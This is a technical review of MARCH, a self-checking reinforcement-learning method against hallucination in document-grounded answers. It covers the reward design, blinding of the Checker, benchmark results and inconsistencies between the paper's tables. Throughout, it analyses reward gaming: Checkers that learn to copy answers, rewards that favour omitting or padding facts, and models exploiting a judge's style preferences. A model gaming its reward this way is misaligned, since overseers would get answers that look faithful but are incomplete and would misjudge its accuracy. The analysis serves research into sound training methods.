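Li and colleagues vary which roles' outputs they train on, how they compute the reward, which model they start from and how many questions the Proposer must write. In every version of MARCH they test, including those in the appendix, the Checker works without seeing the answer. The improvements over the starting model therefore reflect the whole procedure, and without a comparison to the same training with a Checker that sees the answer, we can't tell how much hiding it contributes.

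Adding the Solver's answer to the Checker's prompt and changing nothing else would not give a fair comparison, because Li and colleagues also train the model on the Checker's replies and reward those replies for matching the Solver's values. A Checker that could see the values would soon learn to copy them. Every answer would then get the top reward, right or wrong, and training would fail even if the model had no confirmation bias. A fair comparison would have to train only on the Solver's answers, as some of Li and colleagues' runs do, or use a separate Checker that stays fixed.

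If training rewards a checker for agreeing with an answer, the checker must not see that answer, whatever its biases. This is a better argument for blinding than the one Li and colleagues give, which depends on language models having a confirmation bias. Whether they have one is an empirical question, and it may differ between models.

### Errors that both roles make

Suppose the council notice had included an early estimate of £4.2 million next to the final cost of £2.4 million, and the Solver had used the estimate instead of the final cost. If the Checker made the same mistake, the two values would match and the error would go undetected. An error can also go undetected when it is in the question itself, as the range of percentages was in the Guadeloupe case.

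Some simple arithmetic shows what this costs. Let $N$ be the number of claims, $e$ the share that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong claims for which the Checker gives the same wrong value, and $f$ the share of correct claims that it disputes. Then

$$\text{errors caught} = N e (1 - c), \qquad \text{false alarms} = N (1 - e) f.$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 10 are wrong. If the Checker repeats the mistake on 3 of those 10 and disputes 5% of the 90 correct claims, it catches 7 errors and raises 4.5 false alarms on average. About 61% of its 11.5 flags are correct. The other 88.5 claims pass, and 3 of them are wrong, so the check cuts the error rate among accepted claims from 10% to about 3.4%.

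Blinding can lower only the part of $c$ that comes from seeing the answer. Suppose a Checker that sees the answer would pass 6 of the 10 wrong claims, 3 because the answer influenced it and 3 because it misread the documents. Hiding the answer would reduce the missed errors to the 3 caused by misreading. The false alarms would remain unless blinding also changed how the Checker read the documents.

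False alarms matter more as the Solver improves. If only 2 of the 100 claims are wrong and the Checker has not improved, it catches 1.4 errors and raises 4.9 false alarms. Fewer than a quarter of its flags then mark real errors, so most of the penalties fall on correct claims.

The 3 in 10 is an assumption, and Li and colleagues do not measure the real share. Results from Seo and colleagues give a rough idea of how often unrelated models are wrong on the same statement. On statements with clear labels, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored about 86% on a measure close to accuracy. They agreed on 85.3% of the statements, compared with the roughly 76% expected if their mistakes were independent. This implies that both were wrong on about 7% of the statements, or about half of the roughly 14% that each got wrong. Some of this overlap may come from remaining errors in the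 labels or from both models seeing the statement. Still, two copies of one model reading the same documents probably share at least as many mistakes as two models from different companies.

Seo and colleagues also sorted 68 verifier mistakes by cause. In 32 of them the model had overlooked a detail of the statement, and in 25 it had misinterpreted the evidence. Separate questions might prevent many of the oversights, provided that the Proposer puts the overlooked detail into a question. But a blinded Checker has to interpret the evidence just as a judge does, so blinding doesn't protect it from misinterpretation. Only 5 of the 68 were numerical errors, the kind that MARCH's questions are designed to catch.

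### What a majority vote changes

Li and colleagues do not give the number of replies that go into the Checker's majority vote, so take five as an example. If each reply is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and all wrong replies give the same value, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is about 5.8%, so voting removes most of the Checker's occasional errors. Voting works even better if the wrong replies are spread over several values, because the right answer can then win with fewer votes. If the 4.5 false alarms in the example with 100 claims come from random errors with a 5% chance in each reply, a vote of five would cut them to about 0.1.

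Voting makes the check less reliable when the model makes the same misreading most of the time. If the notice is so confusing that 80% of replies give the early estimate, the estimate wins the vote about 94% of the time. If the Solver made the same mistake, a single reply would catch it one time in five, but the vote would catch it only about one time in seventeen.

The same vote also usually penalizes a Solver that reads the notice correctly. When the Solver writes £2.4 million, the majority answers £4.2 million about 94% of the time, and the Solver then earns −1 for a correct answer. When the Solver writes £4.2 million, it usually avoids the penalty. On a document like this one, the reward would train the model to make the mistake more often.

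## The reward and the joint training

If the model usually misreads a document, the reward can therefore push the Solver towards the error. It pushes the Checker the same way, because Li and colleagues train both roles on the same reward.

### One mismatch fails the answer

They call it the zero-tolerance reward:

$$
R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a}_i \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
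$$

Li and colleagues argue that a single hallucinated claim invalidates the whole chain of reasoning, so a mostly correct answer should earn nothing for its correct parts. That makes sense for a question that takes several steps, where an early wrong date carries into whatever the model works out from it, but less sense for a list of separate facts. If the Guadeloupe answer had given a wrong figure for myoclonus, its figure for the sleep disorder would have been just as useful.

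They compare this with an error-rate reward, which takes off only the share of claims that fail:

$$
R_{\text{ERR}} = -\frac{N_{\text{err}}}{N_{\text{total}}}
$$

The footbridge answer had three questions and one mismatch, so it would earn about −0.33 under the error-rate reward instead of −1.

The two rewards also create different incentives for adding figures to an answer. Suppose an answer contains four figures, each with an independent 90% chance of passing the check. All four pass about 66% of the time, so the average zero-tolerance reward is about −0.34. Adding a fifth figure with a 95% chance of passing lowers the average to about −0.38, because it is one more thing that can fail, so this reward favours leaving out any figure that might fail. Under the error-rate reward, the same addition raises the average from −0.10 to −0.09, because the new figure is safer than the others, which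 favours padding an answer with safe figures. Taken literally, the zero-tolerance formula also gives the top reward to an answer that yields no questions, and the number of questions does fall during training.

### The joint gradient

After each batch, PPO updates the shared weights in roughly this direction:

$$
\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \Bigg[ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \hat{A}^{y}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, D, y_{<t}) + \sum_{t=1}^{|\lambda|} \hat{A}^{\lambda}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\lambda_t \mid \{q_i\}, D, \lambda_{<t}) - \beta \, \nabla_\theta \text{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] \Bigg]
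$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the batch and $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of questions in it. Each question contributes two texts, the Solver's answer $y$ and the Checker's reply $\lambda$, so the sum is divided by $2|\mathcal{B}|$.

The first sum inside the brackets is the basic update for the tokens of the Solver's answer, with $\hat{A}^{y}_t$ as the advantage at position $t$. The second sum does the same for the Checker's reply, including the evidence it writes before each number. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model. The formula leaves out PPO's limit on the size of each update.

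Both texts get the same reward $R$, applied at the last token of each. Their advantages can still differ, because the critic network predicts the reward separately for each text. If it predicted a low reward for the Solver's text and a high one for the Checker's, a match would give the Solver's tokens a large advantage and the Checker's a small one.

The formula does not include the Proposer's text. The Proposer's behaviour still changes because it uses the same weights, but no term directly rewards precise questions or penalises vague ones. Li and colleagues do not explain this omission. Training the Proposer on the same reward would have been risky, because if it received 0 for every match, it could learn to ask only about the safest figures.

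The majority vote makes the reward more reliable for the Solver but may make it less reliable for the Checker. The reward depends on the vote among several Checker replies, but the formula includes only one reply per question, and Li and colleagues do not specify how they choose it. Suppose the Solver writes £2.4 million, four Checker replies agree, and a fifth gives £4.2 million. The reward is 0, the highest possible, so if training uses the fifth reply, the model gets the top reward for a misreading.

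Training on the Checker's reply adds little time, because the system already generates that reply to compute the reward. On the larger of the two training sets, this added 13.7 minutes to a run of several hours.

### Training data and settings

Li and colleagues train separate models on two sets of questions. The STEM set has 4,721 biomedical questions from BioASQ. Each question has between 1 and 157 documents, with an average of nine, and about 30% of the documents are irrelevant. The General set has 9,000 questions that require the model to combine facts from several documents, half from 2WikiMultiHopQA and half from MuSiQue. Each 2WikiMultiHopQA question has ten short documents totalling about 580 words on average, far less text than a MuSiQue question has. All three collections come with reference answers, but the training uses only the questions and documents.

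The main runs start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and go through the data once, in batches of 32 questions. This gives about 148 updates on the STEM set and 281 on the General set, or slightly fewer because prompts longer than 24,567 tokens are dropped. The learning rate is $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $10^{-5}$ for the critic. The drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.001.

The plotted reward rises during training but stays well below its maximum of 0. It goes from nearly −1 to roughly −0.65 on the STEM set, and from roughly −0.9 to −0.4 on the General set. Each answer earns either −1 or 0, so an average of −0.65 means that about 35% of answers pass. Most STEM answers therefore still have at least one mismatch late in training, though some of those mismatches are probably the Checker's mistakes.

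Li and colleagues save the model every 20 updates and report the version with the best average across their evaluation benchmarks. Using the same benchmarks to choose the model and to score it tends to make the results look better than they would on new tests. This also applies to the reward comparisons below.

### The four cases

The reward measures agreement, so it can be wrong for either role. The table shows what happens with the cost of the footbridge repairs, which the council notice gives as £2.4 million, assuming the answer's other figures match.

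| Solver | Checker | Reward for both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2.4) | Right (2.4) | 0 | Both get the top reward for reading the notice correctly |
| Right (2.4) | Wrong (4.2) | −1 | The Solver gets a penalty for a correct figure |
| Wrong (4.2) | Right (2.4) | −1 | The Checker gets a penalty for exposing the error |
| Wrong (4.2) | Wrong (4.2) | 0 | Both get the top reward for the same mistake |

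If both are wrong but give different values, both get −1, as they should.

When the Checker correctly contradicts a wrong answer, as the method requires, the update makes that correct reply less likely. The next time the model checks a similar document, it will be slightly more likely to give a different figure.

A simple model shows when these effects matter. Let $s$ be the probability that the Solver gives the right figure and $c$ the probability that the Checker does. Assume that they err independently and that there is only one wrong figure either could give. The expected reward is minus the probability that they disagree:

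$$
\mathbb{E}[R] = -\big[ s(1-c) + (1-s)c \big], \qquad \frac{\partial \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial s} = 2c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial c} = 2s - 1
$$

The first derivative is positive when $c$ is above one half, so the reward pushes the Solver towards the right figure only if the Checker is usually right. The same is true with the roles reversed.

Suppose the Solver is right 40% of the time and the Checker 90%. The push on the Solver is +0.8, towards the right figure. The push on the Checker is −0.2, away from the right figure and a quarter as strong. Once the Solver improves past 50%, the push on the Checker reverses and both roles move towards the right figure. A good Checker can therefore train a weaker Solver despite being penalised for contradicting it. The Chain-of-Verification experiments give some reason to expect the Checker to be the better of the two, since Llama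 65B was far more accurate on narrow questions than on the lists it had first written.

If both roles are right only 30% of the time, both pushes are −0.4 and training strengthens the mistake. The reward makes the model more consistent, which improves accuracy only where its usual reading is already correct. The threshold of one half assumes that only one wrong figure is possible. When wrong readings are scattered over many values, the two roles rarely agree on the same wrong value, so training can favor a correct reading even if it appears less than half the time.

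In practice the two probabilities can't move separately, because the roles share weights and an update on one document affects how the model reads others. Whether training helps overall depends on whether the documents the model usually reads correctly outnumber those it usually misreads.

### Comparing the rewards

Li and colleagues compare the zero-tolerance reward with the error-rate reward on the General set. On the STEM set, they compare the zero-tolerance reward's usual values, −1 for failure and 0 for success, with 0 for failure and 1 for success. They run each comparison twice, once updating the model on the Solver's answers alone and once on the outputs of both roles.

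| Training set | Roles trained | Reward | Hallucination tests | Multi-step questions | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Solver | Error rate | 69.03 | 29.13 | 51.93 |
| General | Solver | Zero tolerance (−1/0) | 79.55 | 31.60 | 59.00 |
| General | Both | Error rate | 75.81 | 28.33 | 55.46 |
| General | Both | Zero tolerance (−1/0) | 78.84 | 37.80 | 61.25 |
| STEM | Solver | Zero tolerance (0/1) | 66.10 | 27.08 | 49.38 |
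| STEM | Solver | Zero tolerance (−1/0) | 72.38 | 29.20 | 53.87 |
| STEM | Both | Zero tolerance (0/1) | 69.53 | 24.93 | 50.42 |
| STEM | Both | Zero tolerance (−1/0) | 76.56 | 35.73 | 59.06 |

The hallucination column averages RAGTruth's three tasks and FACTS Grounding, and the next column averages three sets of 500 multi-step questions. These averages come from the individual test scores because some of the subtotals Li and colleagues print do not match those scores.

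With both roles trained, the zero-tolerance reward gives a higher overall average than the error-rate reward, 61.25 against 55.46. About 70% of that difference comes from the multi-step questions, which are scored on whether the final answer is correct. On the hallucination tests, zero tolerance leads by only 3 points, and on one of them, FACTS Grounding, the error rate is slightly ahead, at 76.98 against 76.63. With only the Solver trained, the larger gap is on the hallucination tests, at more than 10 points, compared with about 2.5 on the multi-step questions. Zero tolerance has the better overall average in both cases, but it isn't clear what it improves. The differences may be partly due to chance, since Li and colleagues report no repeated runs.

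Training the Checker as well raises the overall average in all four pairs, by 1 to 5 points, so the penalties for rightly contradicting an answer did not cancel out the benefits of training both roles. But the improvement does not always include better faithfulness. With zero tolerance on the General set, it comes entirely from the multi-step questions, while the hallucination average drops slightly.

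### Why −1/0 and 0/1 gave different results

The last comparison is the most puzzling because replacing rewards of −1 and 0 with 0 and 1 only adds 1 to every reward, yet the average falls from 59.06 to 50.42 when both roles are trained.

Adding a constant to the reward should not change the updates if the critic predicts rewards accurately, because the advantages stay the same. In the earlier PPO example, a 0/1 reward and a prediction of 0.3 gave advantages of 0.7 for success and −0.3 for failure. With a −1/0 reward, the critic would predict −0.7 for the same answer, so the advantages would again be $0 - (-0.7) = 0.7$ for success and $-1 - (-0.7) = -0.3$ for failure.

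This no longer holds when training discounts later rewards. Li and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.998 per token. At token $t$ of a text that ends at token $T$, the final reward $R$ is discounted to $\gamma^{T-t}R$. Over 500 tokens the factor is $0.998^{500} \approx 0.37$, so a penalty of 1 at the end of an answer that long counts as only about 0.37 at the beginning. A wrong figure near the start therefore tends to get a weaker correction than one near the end.

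Discounting also makes answer length matter. For the same answer, the discounted 0/1 reward equals the discounted −1/0 reward plus $\gamma^{T-t}$. This extra term is larger for shorter answers, so it rewards brevity.

For example, two answers of 200 and 500 tokens might each have a 40% chance of passing. Over 200 tokens, the discount factor is about 0.67.

| Reward | 200 tokens | 500 tokens | Better |
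|---|---|---|---|
| −1/0 | −0.40 | −0.22 | Longer answer |
| 0/1 | +0.27 | +0.15 | Shorter answer |

A longer answer postpones the likely penalty under the −1/0 reward, while a shorter one brings the possible reward forward under 0/1. Even an accurate critic can't remove this difference, because it predicts an average over the lengths the answer could still reach, while the bonus depends on its actual length.

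This could explain some of the gap. A model trained to write shorter answers has less room to work through a question in steps, and the 0/1 model scored much lower on the multi-step questions, 24.93 against 35.73. But Li and colleagues do not report how long the answers were under each reward, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Repeating both runs with $\gamma = 1$ would test it, since the bonus would then be the same for every length.

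Li and colleagues offer a different hypothesis. They suggest that the 0/1 reward gives too little contrast between different wrong answers because few answers succeed early in training, whereas the −1/0 reward treats accuracy as the default and corrects departures from it. The claim about contrast can't be right as stated, because both rewards give every wrong answer the same score.

A version of the hypothesis could hold while the critic is still inaccurate. If the critic starts by predicting about 0 for everything, almost every early answer gets a negative advantage under the −1/0 reward, and the updates make those answers less likely. Under the 0/1 reward, the same failures get an advantage of about 0 and barely change the model, so it learns mainly from its few successes. The difference should disappear once the critic has learnt how often answers fail, but in a run of fewer than 150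 updates, a slow start could affect the final result.

### All-or-nothing rewards with a fixed judge

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also use an all-or-nothing reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, but they do not train the judge. Their models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, answer ordinary user requests from memory. A search step then picks passages from web pages saved in advance for each request, and the judge, a larger model (Qwen3-32B), compares the whole answer with those passages. The answer earns 1 if the judge finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

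Letting the Checker see the answer would ruin MARCH's training. The judge here does see the answer, but this does less harm because the judge's weights never change, so it can't learn to agree or get worse at contradicting wrong answers. But if it consistently misreads a certain kind of passage, it will still train the answering model to make the same mistake.

The two systems also fail answers for different reasons. MARCH fails an answer if it contains a figure that appears nowhere in the documents. Chen and colleagues' judge looks for contradictions, so it should pass a claim that the passages don't mention. It would therefore miss the invented payer in the footbridge answer, as MARCH does.

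Chen and colleagues compare their reward with VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that the passages support. VeriScore is therefore similar to the error-rate reward. They also try a general LLM judge that rates an answer's quality from 0 to 10. The results for Qwen3-8B are below.

| Reward used in training | Wrong claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
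| None (starting model) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| General LLM judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

In long answers, the binary reward cuts errors only slightly more than VeriScore does, but it preserves reply quality much better as measured by AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge to estimate which replies people would prefer. According to Chen and colleagues, the model trained on VeriScore increased its reward by adding correct but irrelevant facts or by keeping to safe generalities. A proportional reward like VeriScore can encourage such padding.

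VeriScore also differs from the binary reward in checking separate claims for support rather than a whole answer for contradictions. A fairer test of the all-or-nothing rule keeps the binary reward's judge but asks it to rate factuality from 0 to 10. When trained on that rating, the model learnt to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. But a binary score is not enough on its own. The model still became less useful when Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to pass or fail with a cut-off at 0.5. That cut-off tolerates many errors, so this version was binary but not all-or-nothing.

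The binary reward also taught the model to leave things out. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model often replied that it didn't know, which earns the full reward. It did so for 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and its accuracy on the ones it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

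When a model answers from memory, leaving out a doubtful claim is often the best choice. MARCH's Solver is given the documents, so it could look up a doubtful figure instead, but the zero-tolerance scheme gives the same reward for omitting the figure as for stating it correctly.

Chen and colleagues train with GRPO, using rewards of 0 and 1. Rewards of −1 and 0 would have produced identical updates. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and applies no discount, so a constant added to every reward cancels.

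If the drift penalty is weak, the model can omit too much. When Chen and colleagues tested different values of $\beta$, 0.001 led to very short, uninformative replies that earned high rewards, while 0.003 prevented this. They still used 0.001 for their main run with Qwen3-8B, with a rule to stop training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. MARCH also uses 0.001, but a value that is safe for one model and algorithm may not be safe for another.

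## What training with the self-check changed in the answers

MARCH's reward measures whether two roles of one model agree, so a rising reward doesn't prove that the answers have become more faithful. Li and colleagues tested faithfulness separately on public benchmarks, using a different model as the judge. These benchmarks measure the answers the trained model writes, except for ContextualJudgeBench, which tests it as a judge. The scores rose by a wide margin, but it is less clear how much of the rise comes from the self-check.

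### Faithfulness to the documents

The trained model wrote eight answers to each test question. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger Alibaba model, judged each answer separately, and the majority verdict decided the result. The table below gives success rates (%) on RAGTruth's three tasks and on FaithBench. MARCH-STEM and MARCH-General are Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on the STEM and General question sets. For the other models, Li and colleagues copied scores from the FaithJudge leaderboard.

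| Model | Average | FaithBench | Summaries | Business overviews | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.20 | 37.50 | 71.33 | 48.67 | 63.31 |
| MARCH-STEM | 74.93 | 56.94 | 86.67 | 72.67 | 83.45 |
| MARCH-General | 75.23 | 52.78 | 92.67 | 72.00 | 83.45 |
| GLM-4-9B | 73.06 | 61.11 | 87.77 | 52.67 | 90.67 |
| o4-mini (medium effort) | 71.01 | 55.56 | 76.67 | 67.33 | 88.49 |
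| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.17 | 45.83 | 82.00 | 51.33 | 93.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 66.05 | 43.06 | 83.33 | 49.33 | 88.49 |
| Phi-4-mini | 59.30 | 38.89 | 78.67 | 24.67 | 94.96 |

Both training sets raised the average by about 20 points. Chance in the choice of test questions would move MARCH's average by only about 4 points either way, far too little to explain the rise, even though the tests are small. The percentages fit test sets of 150 summaries, 150 overviews, 139 questions and 72 FaithBench articles, so a single FaithBench article changes the score on that test by 1.4 points.

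Llama was a weak model to start from, though, so much of the improvement brings it up to the level of its peers. Every other model in the comparison has a higher average than untrained Llama. GLM-4-9B, which is about the same size and had no MARCH training, comes within about two points of both MARCH models. In question answering, Llama gained 20 points with MARCH but still trails all four of the small open models.

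Business overviews are the exception, with MARCH scoring about 72% and the best small open model 53%. The model writes these overviews from structured Yelp records, which probably contain many figures, and MARCH's questions check figures.

Li and colleagues describe the trained model as competitive with powerful closed models, but the only closed model they include on these four tests is OpenAI's o4-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. Across all 511 test items, MARCH-General failed on 21.5% and MARCH-STEM on 22.5%. All 12 models on the leaderboard in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* have lower rates, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65% and GPT-4.1 at 11.94%. The leaderboard uses a different judge, so MARCH's exact rank is uncertain, but a gap of 15 points to the best models is probably too large to come from the judge alone.

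The claim has more support on FACTS Grounding, where the score rose from 57.09% to 85.23% with the STEM set and 80.12% with the General set. The public leaderboard lists three models from 2024 and 2025 for comparison: GPT-4o at 79.20%, Claude 4 Sonnet at 83.60% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 86.60%. Those scores come from three judges made by different companies, whereas MARCH's come only from Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scores 68.50% on the leaderboard when it writes answers itself. A model can judge better than it writes, but MARCH's 8-billion-parameter model beat its own judge by about 17 points, so the result needs confirming with other judges.

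The improvement over untrained Llama is more reliable. The scores for Llama and MARCH all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 860, but almost none of the leaderboard scores do, so Li and colleagues probably scored Llama with their own judge. That would make the before-and-after comparison fair.

Training also helped a second model, Qwen3-8B. Its average over seven tests rose from 56.84 to 67.90 with the General set and to 68.11 with the STEM set. Most of the gain came from better faithfulness, with its score on RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding together rising from about 49 to 65. Its accuracy on multi-step questions was already 67.30% before training and rose to about 72%.

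### Scores that differ between tables

Li and colleagues report Llama's score on business overviews as 48.67 in their main results but 28.67 in their comparison of rewards. The two figures differ in one digit, so one is probably a misprint. MARCH's scores also differ between the two sets of results.

| Model | Summaries | Business overviews | Question answering | FACTS Grounding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
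| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.33 | 48.67 or 28.67 | 63.31 | 57.09 | 60.10 or 55.10 |
| MARCH-STEM, main results | 86.67 | 72.67 | 83.45 | 85.23 | 82.01 |
| STEM set, both roles trained, reward comparison | 83.33 | 58.67 | 82.73 | 81.51 | 76.56 |
| MARCH-General, main results | 92.67 | 72.00 | 83.45 | 80.12 | 82.06 |
| General set, both roles trained, reward comparison | 89.33 | 66.67 | 82.73 | 76.63 | 78.84 |
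| General set, Solver trained, reward comparison | 88.67 | 66.67 | 82.73 | 80.12 | 79.55 |

According to the paper, the results come from the single saved version with the best average, so the main results and the reward comparison should match. But on the STEM set, they differ by 14 points for business overviews, or 21 of the 150. Generating fresh answers would shift the scores a little, but hardly by that much after a majority vote over eight. MARCH-General also has the same score on FACTS Grounding, 80.12, as the model trained on the Solver's answers alone, so it isn't clear which trained models the main results describe.

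Faithfulness improved a good deal, whichever figures are right. Comparing the lowest MARCH average in the table with the higher Llama average gives a gain of about 16 points, and the most favourable pairing gives 27.

### Multi-step questions and ordinary preference training

For the multi-step tests (usually called multi-hop), Li and colleagues took 500 questions each from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, which is also based on Wikipedia. The model received the passages along with the question, and the judge compared its answer with a reference answer. MARCH's reward never uses reference answers, so the training did not directly reward what these tests measure.

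Llama's average accuracy rose from 19.33% to 35.73% with the STEM set and to 37.80% with the General set. But ordinary preference training did better. In that method, a reward model scores each answer by how much people would probably like it, and reinforcement learning raises the score. Li and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model not tuned for faithfulness to documents. The table gives average accuracy for several starting points before and after MARCH training.

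| Starting point | Training set | Before MARCH | Solver trained | Both roles trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | STEM | 19.33 | 29.20 | 35.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General | 19.33 | 31.60 | 37.80 |
| With preference training | STEM | 44.73 | 48.33 | 49.60 |
| With preference training | General | 48.67 | 51.67 | 53.60 |
| With preference training and ten examples in the prompt | STEM | 48.53 | 49.67 | 61.27 |
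| With preference training and ten examples in the prompt | General | 48.43 | 49.13 | 54.40 |
| With preference training and a prompt to reason step by step | STEM | 50.93 | 52.33 | 59.13 |
| With preference training and a prompt to reason step by step | General | 51.00 | 54.20 | 57.80 |

In the STEM comparison, preference training alone raised accuracy by about 25 points and MARCH alone by about 16. When MARCH followed preference training, it added only about 5 points with either set, unless the prompt also included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Preference training can therefore also provide most of MARCH's gain over plain Llama.

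One reason may be that Llama starts so low, answering only 5.6% of the MuSiQue questions correctly. Almost any training that gets it to use the passages and state an answer clearly could help. The source of that starting score is also unclear. Li and colleagues print the same three Llama scores in two tables, but one caption attributes its baseline results to another paper, while the other says they were produced in "our own environment". If the scores came from the other paper, a different test procedure could account for part of the gain, though it would not affect the comparison between training one role and training both.

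Li and colleagues used only multi-step questions to compare MARCH with preference training. The same comparison on the faithfulness tests would be more useful, because MARCH is meant to improve faithfulness. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 20-point gain depends on checking facts. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think the checking matters, since their model made slightly more wrong claims in long answers after being rewarded for general quality. However, their models answered from memory, so the result may not carry over to RAG.

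The best MARCH model scored 73.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 66.4% for GPT-4o using IRCoT. That MARCH model had also received preference training and had ten worked examples in its prompt. IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning, so GPT-4o probably had to find passages that MARCH received with the question. Even so, GPT-4o scored higher on the other two datasets, with 44.2% against 40.8% on MuSiQue and 78.0% against 69.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

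### What training the Checker adds

Training both the Solver and the Checker gave higher multi-step accuracy than training the Solver alone in all eight rows of the table above, by 1.3 to 11.6 points. For plain Llama on the General set, accuracy rose from 31.60% to 37.80%, or 93 more correct answers out of 1,500, which is more than the choice of test questions would explain. Some rows seem to be the same trained model with a different prompt, so the eight results are probably not independent. But the improvement appears with both training sets and both starting models, and it is the clearest benefit of training the Checker.

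The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. On the General set, the average over RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding was 78.84 with both roles trained and 79.55 with the Solver alone. The whole difference comes from FACTS Grounding, where the model with both roles trained passed 30 fewer of the 860 prompts. The version published in July gives 79.59 for both roles instead of 78.84, which would make the two methods nearly equal. That number is almost the average of the three RAGTruth scores, so Li and colleagues may have left out FACTS Grounding by mistake.

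Training the Checker on the STEM set raised the same average by about 4 points, with improvements on all four tests. The FACTS Grounding score rose by 4.4 points with this training but fell by 3.5 with training on the General set. This difference might come from the training questions or from ordinary variation between training runs, and one run of each kind is not enough to tell which.

Li and colleagues think that training the Checker keeps the model from drifting from the facts during long chains of reasoning. The training may also help simply because the Checker practices finding single facts among many irrelevant documents, and answering a multi-step question takes several such searches in a row.

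A simpler explanation for the multi-step gain is that training both roles gives the model two texts to learn from for each question instead of one. A test could have the Solver write two answers to each question and leave the Checker out of the update. If the gain remained, it would come from the extra text and not from learning to check.

### How the tests may favour MARCH

The General training set comes from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also supply two of the three multi-step tests. Even without seeing reference answers, a model could benefit from familiarity with the style of the questions and passages. The effect seems small, because the model trained only on biomedical questions scored 35.73%, against 37.80% for the General model. With preference training and ten examples in the prompt, the biomedical model did better than the General model.

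Choosing the saved version by its test scores probably matters a little more. Saving a version every 20 updates gives about 7 candidates on the STEM set and 14 on the General set. If all of them were equally good and their average scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 7 would score about 1.4 points above the typical version, and the best of 14 about 1.7 points. These differences are small next to a 20-point gain but close to MARCH's lead over GLM-4-9B.

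The majority vote raises a model's score on questions it usually answers faithfully and lowers it on questions it usually doesn't, which can widen the gap between a good model and a poor one. If a model answers a question faithfully 70% of the time, the chance that at least five of its eight answers are faithful is about 81%. If it answers faithfully only 30% of the time, the chance is about 6%. A user normally gets one answer, so MARCH's percentages are not the chance that this answer will be faithful. The leaderboard models also appear to have had only one answer judged for each source.

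Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favor certain writing styles or answers like its own. It may also be more lenient than the leaderboard's judge, FaithJudge, which is given other answers with the hallucinations already marked. Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge flagged hallucinations more often when given more of these examples. On business overviews, its balanced accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 75.1% for a prompt without examples.

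The MARCH paper mentions giving the judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a "ground-truth reference" but does not specify whether this included the marked answers. If it did not, the judge may have passed answers that FaithJudge would have failed. Business overviews, where MARCH has its largest lead over other small models, would be a likely place for this. Running FaithJudge on MARCH's answers would show whether it happened.

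A judge that scores only faithfulness cannot show whether the answers are still useful. As Tamber and colleagues point out, a model could avoid hallucinations by copying the source. It could also leave out most of the figures, and the zero-tolerance reward gives it an incentive to do so. Li and colleagues do not measure how complete their model's summaries and overviews are. The multi-step results are somewhat reassuring, because a model that left out the answer would fail those questions. However, those questions test short factual answers, not longer texts, where an omission is easy to miss.

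## Verifier agents trained on labelled claims

MARCH rewards a model for agreeing with itself, so a mistake that the model makes in both roles earns the top reward. Training a verifier on human labels removes that problem. The verifier compares a claim with evidence and gives a verdict, and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the annotators' label. If the annotators marked the £4.2 million claim about the footbridge as unsupported, a verifier that accepts it gets no reward for its verdict, even if it misreads the council notice the same way every time.

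The labels do not have to be perfect. Let $v$ be the probability that the verifier gives the true verdict when there are two to choose from, and $\eta$ the probability that the label is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

$$
P(\text{match}) = v(1-\eta) + (1-v)\eta, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial v} = 1 - 2\eta
$$

The reward pushes the verifier towards the true verdict as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, even on documents that the model usually misreads. In the simple model of MARCH, the corresponding push on the Solver was $2c - 1$, where $c$ was the accuracy of the model's own Checker, so it was negative on exactly those documents.

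The systems below train only the checking side. The model that writes the answers stays the same.

### Rewarding the evidence as well as the verdict

A verdict carries little information, because a verifier choosing among three verdicts will guess right a third of the time. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, therefore also reward their verifier for finding the right evidence. It receives a claim and a search engine over a fixed collection of text, but no documents. It writes a plan, alternates between searching and reasoning for up to three searches, and then answers "support", "refute" or "not enough info", with a list of the passages it relied on. The reward is

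$$
R = w \cdot R_{\text{label}} + \frac{|E_{\text{pred}} \cap E_{\text{gold}}|}{|E_{\text{pred}} \cup E_{\text{gold}}|} + R_{\text{format}}
$$

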